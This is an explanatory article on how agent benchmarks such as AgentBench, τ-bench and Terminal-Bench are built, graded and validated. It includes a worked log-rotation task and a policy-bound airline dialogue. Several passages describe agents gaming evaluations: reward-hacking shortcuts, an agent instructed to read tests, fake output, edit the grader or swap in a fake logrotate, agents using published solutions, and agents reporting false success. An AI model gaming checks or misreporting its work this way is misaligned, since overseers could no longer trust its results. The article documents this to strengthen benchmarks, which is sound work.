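# Design and validity of benchmarks for language-model agents

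## What an agent benchmark consists of and what validity means

A machine-learning benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring what a model does with them, which lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. In an agent benchmark, each item is a task. A language model receives tools, such as a command line or functions that read and write a shop's order database, takes as many steps as the task needs, and gets a score for the result. AI developers report these scores when they release new models, and other people take them as evidence of what the models can do. The strength of that evidence depends on the many components around the model and on an argument, which developers often leave unstated, that the score reflects the ability.

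### From answering questions to acting

The older kind of test pairs a question with a known answer. A typical example is GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. The model writes a short answer to each problem and scores a point if it exactly matches the reference answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, uses GSM8K to name the parts of such a test: a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task that stands in for it (the word problems) and a metric (exact match). Each prompt contains everything the model needs, and the model's answer to one problem doesn't change the next.

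An agent changes the conditions of its own test. If it deletes a configuration file at step three, the file is gone at step ten, and the final check may well test for it. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. The process consists of sets of states, actions, task instructions and observations, a transition function that gives the next state after the agent acts, and a reward function. "Partially observable" means that the agent sees only the observations, such as the output of a command, and never the whole state at once.

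In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) count a test as interactive only if the system acts in a loop with tools, an environment, users or other agents, what it meets next depends at least partly on what it did before, and this dependence matters for the evaluation. A two-step task can qualify if the first tool call changes what the second one finds, but a long dialogue with later prompts fixed in advance does not. Xuan and colleagues would keep question-and-answer tests, which are cheap to run, repeatable and easy to compare, and use interactive tests where interaction is part of the ability being tested.

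Before AgentBench appeared in August 2023, researchers often tested language agents on text games with a short list of permitted moves. In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux shell, a database, a web shop and a card game. In June 2024, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) gave the agent a simulated customer to talk to and a written company policy to follow. Its successor, τ²-bench, has a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, so a support call may need both sides to act (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Terminal-Bench appeared in May 2025 with 80 command-line tasks, and a harder version 2.0 followed that November (Terminal-Bench, 2025). It has since become more like maintained software. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists task counts that went from 80 to 89, then to 74 in July 2026 and 66 in August, and the current run instructions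 already name version 4.1.0. Under the numbering scheme adopted with 4.0, a change in the first digit means that old trials need rerunning, a change in the second means that they need only regrading, and a change in the third means that old results stand. Readers need to know which version a score comes from, since Anthropic's model Fable 5 passed 83.8 percent of trials on version 2.1 and 33.8 percent on version 3.0.

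### One trial, from instruction to score

A task from the retail half of τ-bench illustrates these parts. The customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt and sad, and she keeps her replies short.

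At the start, the agent knows none of this. The description is a private instruction to the *user simulator*. This second language model (GPT-4 in the original benchmark) plays Mei and reveals her wishes in conversation. It cannot see the agent's interactions with the shop's database.

The *agent*, or *executor*, is the system under test. It consists of a language model, which only produces text, and the software around it, called the *harness* (some papers say *scaffold*). The harness gives the model the policy and the list of tools, carries out the tool calls it writes, puts the results back into its context and starts the next step. Any score measures the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly. Anthropic distinguishes this agent harness from an "evaluation harness", the infrastructure that launches trials, records them and adds up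 the grades, but Terminal-Bench's launch post calls that infrastructure just the "harness".

The *environment* in Mei's case is a database of 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, which the agent can read and change only through 15 tools. Each tool call has a fixed effect on the database. Mei's replies vary between attempts because the simulator samples them, and the agent's replies vary too. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. A competent agent therefore looks up the order, finds that Mei cannot have both, tells her that the return is worth 54.04 and the exchange 41.64, and files the return.

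When the simulator sends an agreed stop signal, the trial is over and the *grader* takes the result. In τ-bench the grader is a short program that computes

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the correct return would leave behind, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to Mei contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". Either factor can be 0, and then the trial fails. The agent may look things up in any order and phrase its messages as it likes. What it says about its own success carries no weight: Anthropic gives the example of an agent that announces a booked flight, where the thing to check is whether a reservation exists in the database.

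A Terminal-Bench trial has no customer. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the parts of a task as a written instruction, a container (an isolated, reproducible computer system), a suite of tests that serves as the grader, and a *reference solution*. The agent never receives the reference solution, which is included to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts this solution.

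In work on agents that learn from experience, "executor" has a narrower meaning. It is a fixed acting model that receives plans, memories or skills from another component. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) pairs a frozen executor, which training never changes, with a trainable curator. After each task, the curator reads the *trajectory*, the full record of messages, tool calls and results, and then adds, edits or deletes short files of advice. The executor retrieves the relevant files before its next task. On ALFWorld, a text-based world of household chores, the small model Qwen3-8B succeeded on 47.9 percent of tasks by itself and on 61.2 percent with the trained curator's files. The acting model was the same both times, so the 13-point gain came from the curator. The gain also depended on which curator was used, since the same executor succeeded on only 50.7 percent of tasks when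 the curator was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that had not been trained for the role. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and tests whether skills developed with one executor still help a different one. A success rate from such a system measures the executor together with the component that advises it, not the executor's ability alone.

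### Construct, task and outcome validity

Psychologists cannot measure a personality trait directly, as they can height, so they use a test in its place and must show that the test is a good substitute. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the thing the test targets. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's abilities as quantities that also cannot be measured directly, and adopts two checks that Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955. Scores from different tests of one ability should agree (convergent validity), and the pattern of agreement should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity).

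Bean and colleagues give an example of failed construct validity. Students take the AIME, a mathematics competition, without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's high score on the AIME therefore does not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) divides the validity of agent benchmarks into two conditions that a benchmark builder can check.

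A task has *task validity* when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability that the task targets. τ-bench tasks lack this validity when the user requests something that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct result is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns nothing achieves it without knowing the ticket rules.

*Outcome validity* holds when the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, grades each patch by running unit tests. An incorrect patch can pass if the tests miss an edge case.

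Both definitions say "if and only if", and each half prevents a different mistake. For task validity, "only if" means that an agent without the ability cannot pass by some other route. Such a route is a *shortcut*, and many papers call its use reward hacking. The "if" means that an agent with the ability will pass, so an impossible task is invalid because even capable agents fail it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses mostly on passes. It argues that a score supports a claim of capability only when the whole protocol keeps that capability necessary for success. The protocol consists of the environment, the flow of information to the agent, the scoring function and any evidence that the agent succeeded in the intended way. An agent that looks up a published answer may have broken no rule, but its score is still misleading if the task was meant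 to test problem-solving.

Outcome validity also fails when a grader passes an agent that should fail or fails one that should pass. Yao and colleagues concede that a τ-bench agent could violate the policy by filing Mei's return without asking her to confirm it, and still pass. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a τ²-bench airline policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader failed the model.

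The two conditions are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Zhu and colleagues treat the silent agent as a problem of task validity, but it could equally be a fault in the grader. If the task includes telling the customer why the ticket cannot be changed, the grader passed an agent that had not done the task. For someone repairing the benchmark, the classification matters less than the fix, which here might be a check on what the agent told the customer.

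### From passed trials to a claim about use

Few people care about Mei Davis's water bottle. They want to know whether the agent can handle returns, and then whether it will handle them in a real shop. The reasoning runs

passed these trials → can do this kind of task → will do it in use

and each arrow needs its own support. The idea comes from educational testing. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, take from Samuel Messick the view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so one score can be good evidence for a modest claim and poor evidence for a larger one. Michael Kane turned the interpretation into a series of inferences, which *AgentStripes* (2026) lists for the assessment of agents as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. Kane compared them to the spans of a bridge. As Freiesleben and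 Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, put it, a single failing span may invalidate the conclusion even if the others hold.

Passing a benchmark task means only that the agent's work met the grader's checks. Hua and colleagues describe a task from the coding benchmark APEX-SWE in which the agent has to write a script that uploads the rows of a user file to cloud storage. Six tests check that the script runs and that it writes a non-empty file to the right place, but none of them compares the rows with the original. A pass is therefore evidence that the upload works, but not that the uploaded data are correct.

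The first arrow begins as a problem of statistics. Suppose that an agent attempts n tasks once each, and let r_i be 1 if it passes task i and 0 if it fails. The observed success rate is

p̂ = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

and it serves as an estimate of p, the expected success rate over the whole population of tasks from which these n came. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that suffice for this step. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them (*contamination*). They must be independent draws from one population. And there must be enough of them. Agent benchmarks sit awkwardly with the condition about draws, since people usually write the tasks by hand and there is no list of all possible customer requests to draw from. Random sampling is rare in language-model benchmarks generally: Bean and colleagues found it in 17.1 percent of those they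 reviewed.

Even a perfect estimate of p applies only to tasks like the ones in the set, and "this kind of task" usually covers more. Freiesleben and Zezulka divide the further inference into extrapolation, from one benchmark to other benchmarks of the same thing, and conceptualisation, from benchmarks to the activity itself. Their main case is ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the original recipe, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. The case shows that a comparison between models can hold on a new test set even when their scores change, though agent benchmarks may not behave the same way.

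Inferring how an agent will perform in real use from its benchmark score requires accounting for everything the test setting left out. SWE-bench, an example from Hua and colleagues, tests whether an agent can fix a bug in a snapshot of the code, but leaves out code review and deployment. In τ-bench, a language model with a script plays the customer. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks, so applying most scores to real use requires some extrapolation.

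Freiesleben and Zezulka set further conditions for a decision to deploy. The decision rule must reflect the value of the outcomes, be fair across groups of people, and have no harmful effects on the wider system. A shop that knows its agent will handle nine returns in ten correctly still has to find out how it mishandles the tenth. A wrongly refused return and a wrongly issued refund each count as one failed trial, but they may cost the shop and the customer very different amounts.

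## Command-line tasks and how they are built and run

In a command-line task, the agent gets a Linux machine and a job to do on it, such as counting files or repairing a broken service. The earliest tests of this kind were much simpler. *TerminalWorld* (2026) traces the development of these tests from NL2Bash, a 2018 dataset for translating English requests into shell commands, through InterCode (2023), which ran a model's commands and returned the output, to Terminal-Bench, which uses long jobs in a live shell. The operating-system tasks in AgentBench, also from 2023, already have nearly every part of the format that Terminal-Bench uses today.

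### AgentBench's operating-system tasks

Liu and colleagues built 144 of these tasks for AgentBench's test set. Each starts in a fresh Ubuntu container, and a setup script can add users, files or settings. Some tasks are questions with a fixed answer, such as how many users have a home directory outside `/home`. Others require changing the machine, such as by making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own.

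In each round, the model writes a thought and then chooses one action. It can run shell commands and receive the output in the next round, or it can end the trial by giving an answer or declaring the job finished. By default, a model that exceeds eight rounds fails. The software truncates long output, and the instructions forbid commands that wait for keyboard input.

The prompt includes one solved example, which asks how many files are in `/etc`. The agent in the example lists the directory, finds that the software has cut the listing short, counts the lines with `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, and answers 220. That number includes subdirectories such as `cron.hourly`. Someone who didn't count directories as files would get a smaller number, and a grader that compares exact answers can accept only one of the two numbers.

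To grade a trial, the software runs a list of scripts f_1, …, f_n. If o_0 is the agent's answer and o_k is the output of script k, then

o_k = f_k(o_0, o_1, …, o_{k−1})

so every script can use the answer and whatever the earlier scripts produced. The agent passes if and only if all n scripts exit with code 0, which on Linux means that a program ended without an error. For a question, f_1 might work out the correct number inside the container and f_2 might compare it with o_0. For a job that changes the machine, the scripts can leave the answer aside and inspect the files.

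Writing command-line tasks by hand is slow. Liu and colleagues started with 6,000 Stack Overflow questions. Eight annotators picked hard ones and turned them into tasks, spending about two hours on each. This produced about half of the instructions. GPT-4 generated most of the other half, even though it was also one of the 27 models tested. Liu and colleagues kept a generated task only if its setup script ran cleanly and its sample solution passed the grader. The 27 models had an average success rate of 10.8 percent on the operating-system tasks.

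### The Terminal-Bench format

Eight rounds are enough to count files but hardly to build a Linux kernel from source, a task in the first Terminal-Bench. The current version allows up to eight hours for a trial. Each task is a folder, and Harbor's *Task Structure*, part of the documentation for the software that has run the benchmark since version 2.0, gives its main files:

- `instruction.md` describes the job in plain language.
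- `Dockerfile` is the recipe for the container image, so it fixes the starting state.
- `solve.sh` contains the reference solution.
- `test.sh` runs the tests on what the agent leaves behind.
- `task.toml` holds settings such as the time limit.

The 2025 format had much the same parts, but task authors often mistakenly copied the tests into the container image, where an agent could find them, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*. The newer layout prevents this and also allows scores between 0 and 1, though the Terminal-Bench leaderboard still reports the share of tasks that an agent fully solves.

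The project wrote a deliberately simple agent called Terminus to compare models neutrally. Its only tool is a terminal window, which the model operates by sending keystrokes. Terminus can therefore open a text editor or respond to a program's requests for input, which AgentBench ruled out. It can also get stuck doing so. In an example from Terminal-Bench's first release post, Terminus with GPT-4.1 opened the editor nano while building the kernel, failed to operate it properly, and gave up without trying another tool.

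Most leaderboard entries now use an AI company's own agent software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The launch command in Terminal-Bench's *Run* instructions specifies the benchmark version, agent software and model separately, and sets the number of trials per task to five.

Every task needs a final state that tests can check, which rules out some reasonable requests. An early Terminal-Bench guide rejects a question about today's *New York Times* headline because the right answer depends on the day. It also rejects drawing the first two levels of a Sierpinski triangle, a nested geometric pattern, in a text editor. The instruction doesn't specify which characters to use, how large to draw the triangles or whether to count a level zero, so the test writer would have to pick one reading arbitrarily.

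### A worked example: repairing log rotation

The following task is fictional and much smaller than a real one, but it has all the same parts. It concerns logrotate, a standard Linux program that renames a growing log file at regular intervals, starts a new one and deletes the oldest. The agent receives this instruction:

> Log rotation for the web shop on this machine has stopped working, and /var/log/shop/app.log keeps growing. Repair it. When root runs logrotate with /etc/logrotate.d/shop, the existing entries must move to an older file, and the running shop must write new entries to app.log. Do not lose any entries. You have 20 minutes.

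In the starting state, the shop is running and adds a line to its log for every page that a visitor requests. The configuration file contains:

```
/var/log/shop/app.log {
    daily
    rotate 7
    missingok
    create 0640 shop shop
}
```

The task's author has planted two faults. The user `shop` owns the log directory, but every member of the group `shop` can also write to it, and logrotate will not rotate logs there when run as root. The configuration also lacks a step that makes the shop reopen its log, which is needed because a running program keeps writing to the file it opened even after another program renames it. The shop reopens its log when it receives the signal HUP, which is documented in a README in its folder.

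A capable agent might proceed like this:

1. It prints the configuration and the permissions of the log directory.
2. It forces a rotation with `logrotate -f /etc/logrotate.d/shop`. The command fails with an error about insecure permissions, which recommends adding a `su` line to the configuration.
3. It adds `su shop shop`, which makes logrotate work as the user `shop`, and tries again. The error is gone, and a file called `app.log.1` appears.
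4. It lists the directory a minute later. The new `app.log` is empty, while `app.log.1` is still growing.
5. It finds the README and adds a `postrotate` step with the command `kill -HUP "$(cat /run/shop.pid)"`, which sends the signal after each rotation.
6. It rotates once more, requests a page from the shop, finds the new line in `app.log` and stops.

An agent that stopped after step 3 would have seen the error disappear and could sincerely report success, with the log still broken.

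The tests then request a page called `/before`, force a rotation, and request a page called `/after`. The agent passes if logrotate exits with code 0, `app.log` contains the line for `/after` but not the one for `/before`, and all older lines are still somewhere in the directory, compressed or not. The agent that stopped at step 3 fails because the line for `/after` goes to the wrong file.

Now suppose that the author had written this test instead:

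```
assert "su shop shop" in open("/etc/logrotate.d/shop").read()
```

Another agent might fix the permissions by running `chmod g-w /var/log/shop`, which removes the group's write access. The shop runs as the directory's owner, so it can still write there, and logrotate can now work as root. With the same HUP step added, rotation works, but this agent fails the test because its configuration has no `su` line, while the agent that stopped after step 3 passes. Bercovich, in *What Makes a Good Terminal Bench Task*, warns against "brittle source-code checks" like this one and recommends testing outcomes, so that any correct solution can pass.

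### How a task gets into Terminal-Bench 3.0

The Terminal-Bench team asked the public to contribute tasks for version 3.0 that resemble paid computer work. They aimed for 100 tasks, with the best models solving at most 30 percent at release. They required that a solution pass "if and only if it correctly completes the task", a condition that Zhu and colleagues call outcome validity.

A contributor first posts a proposal, which a judge model and a human reviewer assess before anyone spends days building the task. Once a maintainer approves the proposal, the contributor writes the task and submits it to the public repository. The submission then goes through automated checks, and according to Scale Labs, which contributed tasks, no person looks at it until it has passed them.

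Terminal-Bench reviewer Justin Bauer describes the next steps. Static checks inspect the folder structure and file paths without running the task. They also look for a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets AI developers recognise benchmark files and exclude them from training data. A judge model then assesses the task against 35 criteria, including whether a reader could work out from the instruction alone what the tests will require, and whether the task is hard for a real reason or merely tedious.

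Two trial runs involve no model. In one, the software applies the reference solution, which must earn full marks. In the other, it leaves the machine untouched, which must score zero. Both runs repeat automatically whenever someone changes the task. AgentBench already used the reference solution in this way, and the do-nothing run also catches tests that an untouched machine would pass. Neither run detects the faulty log-rotation test, because the reference solution contains the `su` line and passes, while the original configuration lacks it and fails.

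Trials by strong agents are more likely to expose that fault. Reviewers read the trajectories to determine whether a failure came from the agent's limits, an unclear instruction or a broken environment. If an agent had used `chmod` and failed, a reviewer could have seen that its log rotation worked. This depends on an agent happening to use `chmod` and a reviewer noticing that the solution worked.

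The reviewers also run an agent with explicit instructions to cheat. It may read the test files, fake the output or edit the grader. In the log-rotation task, it could replace the logrotate program with a script that moves lines between files so that the tests pass. When a cheat succeeds, the author often has to rewrite the tests, typically to check the final state instead of the method.

Human reviewers have the author revise the task over several rounds. Experts in the relevant field judge whether the task is realistic and whether its instruction matches the tests, and a senior reviewer takes part before the task is added to the benchmark.

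Some faults still get through this demanding process. After the 3.0 set was complete, Bauer checked whether its hardest tasks were possible and found a few that were not, though each had passed every stage. In some cases the tests required something other than what the instructions indicated, and in others the time limit was too short for the work that the reference solution assumed. Version 2.0 had also gone through extensive manual and model-assisted checking, but Terminal-Bench (2026) later repaired 28 of its 89 tasks.

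### Separate containers and an open internet

In Terminal-Bench 3.0, the agent works in one container and the tests run in another. When a trial ends, the software copies the agent's output files, which the project calls artifacts, from the first container to the second. The project gives two reasons for this design. First, an agent with full control of its own container could tamper with tests or programs there, and the separation blocks many such tricks. If an agent installed a fake logrotate program, for example, the tests would still use a clean copy. Second, the project can run corrected tests on the saved artifacts from old trials without rerunning the agents. Artifacts include database snapshots, compiled programs, machine-checkable proofs, engineering drawings and musical scores.

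Under this arrangement, the grade depends partly on which artifacts are copied to the second container. If the log-rotation task copied only the configuration file, the `chmod` repair would be lost, and a correct solution would fail even with well-written tests. The artifact would have to be an archive of the configuration and the log directory, with owners and permissions intact. An archive cannot contain a running program, so the second container would also have to start its own copy of the shop. A second container does not protect against a false result inside the artifact itself, because that result is copied too.

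Agents in version 3.0 can use the internet. The project argues that agents show their abilities best with their full set of tools, and an engineer repairing log rotation would probably search for the error message too. However, internet access makes trials harder to repeat. The first Terminal-Bench had a task about downloading a YouTube video, and the project acknowledged when it released version 2.0 that a solution could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots.

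An agent might also find a published solution. The project tells agents not to look for task-specific solutions or hints and calls this "surprisingly effective". The rule still depends on agents obeying it, and version 4.0 dropped two tasks because their solutions had become public. The static checks make sure that the grader, unlike the agent, cannot download anything during a trial, so a change to a website cannot alter the verdict.

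### The tasks and the current scores

Version 3.0 has 74 tasks, fewer than the 100 the project wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists their seven domains as software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. Terminal-Bench's public list includes `memcached-backdoor`, `medical-claims-processing`, `freecad-impeller`, `lean-midpoint-proof`, `live-database-cutover` and `satb-audio-transcription`. Some tasks need a graphics processor and some use several containers at once. The project also publishes subsets for people who cannot run those.

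At launch, the best result was 34.4 percent, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, slightly above the project's target ceiling of 30 percent. Version 4.0 kept 66 of the 74 tasks. The table gives the three best results from Artificial Analysis and the three best from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. Artificial Analysis ran its own trials, and its results were current in early December 2026. The leaderboard includes models released up to 29 September.

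| Model | Success rate, version 4.0 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 67.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 65.2% | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 64.1% | Artificial Analysis |
| Opus 5.5 (in Claude Code) | 64.8% ± 3.1 | Terminal-Bench |
| Sonnet 5.5 (in Claude Code) | 61.8% ± 2.9 | Terminal-Bench |
| GPT-6 Astra (in Codex) | 58.2% ± 2.8 | Terminal-Bench |

The margins in the table reflect variation between runs. They are around three points, as large as the gaps between neighbouring models, so the exact order at the top means little. Scores have improved over time by much more than these margins. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, solved 44.5 percent of the tasks in version 4.0 on the project's leaderboard, and the best result in December was more than 20 points higher. Version 4.1 has the same tasks but updated tests, so its scores can differ from these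 even when the agents' work is the same.

### What grading the final state gains and misses

Grading the final state lets the task's author write tests without foreseeing how an agent will work. Both repairs of the permissions in the log-rotation task can pass, and so can one the author didn't anticipate. A grader that compared each agent's commands with the reference solution would mostly measure how closely the agent followed the author's approach. Tests on files are also easy to repeat, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun them on the same artifact.

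An agent's actions affect its result only if they leave a trace that the tests examine. For example, an agent could make the shop reopen its log by restarting the shop after each rotation, even though this interrupts customers in the middle of a purchase. The agent would still pass because the log files end up in the right places.

Logrotate also has a `copytruncate` option, which copies the log and then empties the original, so the shop never needs to reopen its log. Lines written between the two steps are lost. The instruction forbids losing entries, but tests that request one page before the rotation and one after it will almost never catch the loss. The task author could catch it by sending the shop a steady stream of requests during the rotation and counting the lines afterwards, and could detect restarts by comparing the shop's process number before and after. Better tests can make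 some faults in the process visible in the final state, but not all. An agent that read the customers' private data while looking for the README would leave the same log files as one that did not.

Pass-or-fail scoring of the final state also gives very different failures the same score. The agent that stopped at step 3 found and repaired one of the two faults, but it gets the same zero as an agent that did nothing. An agent's report on its work doesn't affect the score either. The first Terminal-Bench release post describes an agent that was fitting curves to a light spectrum and overlooked that the file gave wavelengths instead of the usual wavenumbers. The agent said it was checking its results for plausibility, then accepted negative peak heights. The tests can reject those numbers, but an agent that admitted the fit was nonsense would have scored no better, even though its user would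 have been much better off.

The success rate also does not account for cost. On the project's leaderboard, a complete run with Opus 5.5 cost about $4,700, while GPT-6.1 Sol reached 58.2 percent for about $600. The leaderboard lists cost next to the score, and readers have to weigh the two themselves.

The need for a checkable final state also tends to exclude work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as explaining to a colleague why the log rotation broke, because a script can't easily test it. The project also selects hard tasks over everyday chores that every model can do. *TerminalWorld* raises the related concern that tasks in existing terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do, so high scores may be weak evidence of how well an agent handles routine work. A score of 67 percent on version 4.0 is therefore a success rate on 66 hard jobs that a script can check, not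 a direct estimate of how much ordinary command-line work the agent could take over.

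## Customer-service tasks with a simulated user

A customer-service agent has to learn what the customer wants through conversation, whereas a Terminal-Bench agent gets the whole task in its instruction. The customer-service agent may also have to refuse part of the request because company rules forbid it. τ-bench and its successors, developed by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, test these skills with a simulated customer. The benchmarks have grown from two text-only domains in 2024 to include technical support for phones, banking and spoken calls.

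### The parts of τ-bench and who can see them

The first τ-bench has two domains, a retail shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. The airline's database holds 500 customers, 300 flights between 20 US cities and 2,000 reservations. The airline's agent has 13 tools, six of which change the database, for example by booking a flight or issuing a travel certificate. The agent also receives the company's policy, a few pages of rules in plain English, in its system prompt.

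Nobody in a trial sees everything:

| | Agent | User simulator | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | yes | no | no |
| Customer's private instruction | no | yes | no |
| Conversation | yes | yes | agent's messages only |
| Tool calls and their results | yes | no | no |
| Database | through tools | no | final state |
| Target database and required information | no | no | yes |

A person applied the policy's rules in advance to work out what the database should look like after a correct conversation. The grader does not take the policy as input, so the rules affect the score only through this expected database state.

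The tools enforce some of the rules. If the agent tries to exchange an item from an order that hasn't been delivered, the exchange tool returns an error. Other rules depend entirely on the agent. The airline's cancellation tool, for instance, cancels a reservation even if the policy forbids it.

Yao and colleagues tested how much the written policy mattered by removing it from the agent's prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent in the airline domain, but only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent in retail. Most of the retail successes evidently needed little beyond common sense and the tools, so a high retail score is weak evidence that an agent can follow unfamiliar rules. An airline score is better evidence, at least for models that can use the policy. GPT-3.5's airline success rate was only 10.8 percent with the policy and fell just 1.2 points without it.

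### The loop and the grading rule

A conversation starts with the customer's request. The agent then takes one action at a time, either a tool call or a message to the customer. A tool call runs a Python function on the database and returns the result to the agent, which then acts again. If the agent sends a message, the simulator replies as the customer. The conversation ends when the simulator writes a fixed stop marker, and the agent may take at most 30 actions.

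Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. Yao and colleagues set it to 0 for the agent and 1 for the model that simulates the customer, so the customer's wording varies between trials.

The rule from Mei's case, r = r_action × r_output, applies to every task. To define the target database, an annotator lists the data-changing tool calls that a correct agent would make. The comparison with this target covers the whole database, so an agent that files Mei's return correctly but also changes her address fails. The factor r_output is 1 whatever the agent wrote, unless the task lists information that the customer must receive.

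An exact comparison is fair only if a task has one correct final state, so the private instructions are very specific. If an instruction left out how the customer wants to pay, the simulator might choose a gift card in one trial and a credit card in the next, and the final databases would differ. To find and fix such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran a GPT-4-turbo agent on each draft, read the conversation and rewrote the instruction. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those the agent rarely or never solved. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks with one agent may have introduced some bias.

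They also read 40 failed GPT-4o conversations from the retail domain. Four failed because the instruction contained a typo or an ambiguity, which they then fixed. The other 36 were the agent's fault. In more than half of those, the agent gave a tool a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made a wrong decision. For example, one customer, Yusuf Rossi, wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. The rule that limited Mei also applied to him, so the agent should have put both items into one request. Instead, it exchanged one straight away and could then no longer exchange the other.

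### An airline request that the policy forbids

Yao and colleagues illustrate the airline domain with a customer, Mia Li, who wants to change her latest reservation and fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The policy bars agents from changing flights on basic economy tickets like hers, but allows them to cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. In the simulated world it is 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024, and Mia booked 21 hours earlier, at 6 p.m. the previous day. The agent refuses the change but offers to cancel the reservation and book a new one. Mia tells it to cancel, and the cancellation changes the database.

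If Mia had booked one day earlier, the right outcome would be different. In a made-up variant of the task, she booked at 6 p.m. on 13 May without travel insurance, and her flight is still going ahead. The simulator playing Mia has a private instruction to request a cancellation if a change is impossible, insist once, refuse to pay for a different cabin, and then give up.

Mia asks for the new flight and gives her user ID. The agent calls `get_user_details`, which returns her reservation numbers, and then `get_reservation_details`, which returns the cabin, booking time and insurance status. The agent tells her that it cannot change the flight, so she asks it to cancel the reservation instead. The agent asks why, because some reasons would allow a cancellation, and she answers that her plans have changed. She booked 45 hours ago and none of the exceptions applies, so the agent refuses again.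 Mia complains that this is unfair. The agent repeats the rule, she gives up, and the simulator writes the stop marker.

The agent has made two tool calls, both lookups. The annotator listed no changes for this task, so the target is the starting database and the agent passes.

An agent fails this task if it changes the database. It could do so by cancelling, since the cancellation tool doesn't check the 24-hour rule, or by giving Mia a $50 travel certificate to console her. An agent that did nothing would pass. So would one that wrongly transferred her to a human colleague, because a transfer leaves the database as it was, even though the policy reserves transfers for requests outside the agent's powers.

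Mia refuses to pay for another cabin, which closes a gap in the policy. Any passenger may pay to move to a higher cabin, and business-class passengers may always cancel. Without that refusal, an agent could offer to upgrade her to business class and then cancel her booking. This would break no written rule and might save her money, but it would change the database, so the agent would fail the trial. Task writers have to anticipate such routes and sometimes miss one, as they did with the loophole that Opus 4.5 found in the airline policy.

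### Why designers simulate the customer

Many earlier tests of customer dialogue used recorded conversations, which only work while the agent does what the original agent did. If the customer's next recorded line is "then cancel it", it makes no sense when the agent has just asked for a user ID. A simulator that follows hand-written rules can react to the agent, but only in ways that its author foresaw. A language model playing the customer can answer unexpected questions in natural wording while still pursuing the customer's goals. Because its wording varies, researchers can also repeat a task to see whether the agent succeeds every time, which pass^k measures.

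People could play the customer more realistically, but a simulated customer is more practical for large numbers of conversations. Yao and colleagues ran 12 models on 165 tasks at least three times each, for a total of at least 5,940 conversations. The simulated customer cost them 23 cents per retail conversation, and it can be given the same instruction again whenever someone wants to test a new model. Because the grader compares databases, nobody has to judge the conversations afterwards.

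Human participants are still useful for measuring things that a database doesn't record. In Artificial Analysis's Speech Agent Arena, paid and screened participants talk to voice agents and rate them. In the August 2026 results, participants tended to prefer models that responded quickly and sounded natural. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was the most popular model, while Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed the most tasks, at 94.7 percent.

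The main drawback of a simulated customer is that it makes mistakes. Yao and colleagues mention a customer who accepts the lamp that the agent recommends without checking whether it has the features he wants. They argue that real customers are also careless and that a good agent should cope. That is fair, but it doesn't excuse a simulator that contradicts its own instruction. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, had annotators read conversations in the two original domains. The simulator made mistakes in 40 percent of the retail conversations and 47 percent of the airline ones. Its mistakes made the task impossible to complete in 12 percent of the retail conversations and 13 percent of the airline ones.

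### τ²-bench and a customer who can act

In technical support, the customer has the broken phone, so the agent has to talk them through the repair. In the telecom domain of τ²-bench, the agent has 13 tools for the company's records, and the user simulator has 30 tools for a simulated phone, half for reading its state and half for changing it. If a customer abroad has no mobile data, the agent may have to enable roaming on the account and then get the customer to switch it on in the phone's settings.

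Formally, this is a two-player version of the decision process that Liu and colleagues used for AgentBench. Each player has its own actions and observations, only one acts at a time, and a single reward depends on the final state.

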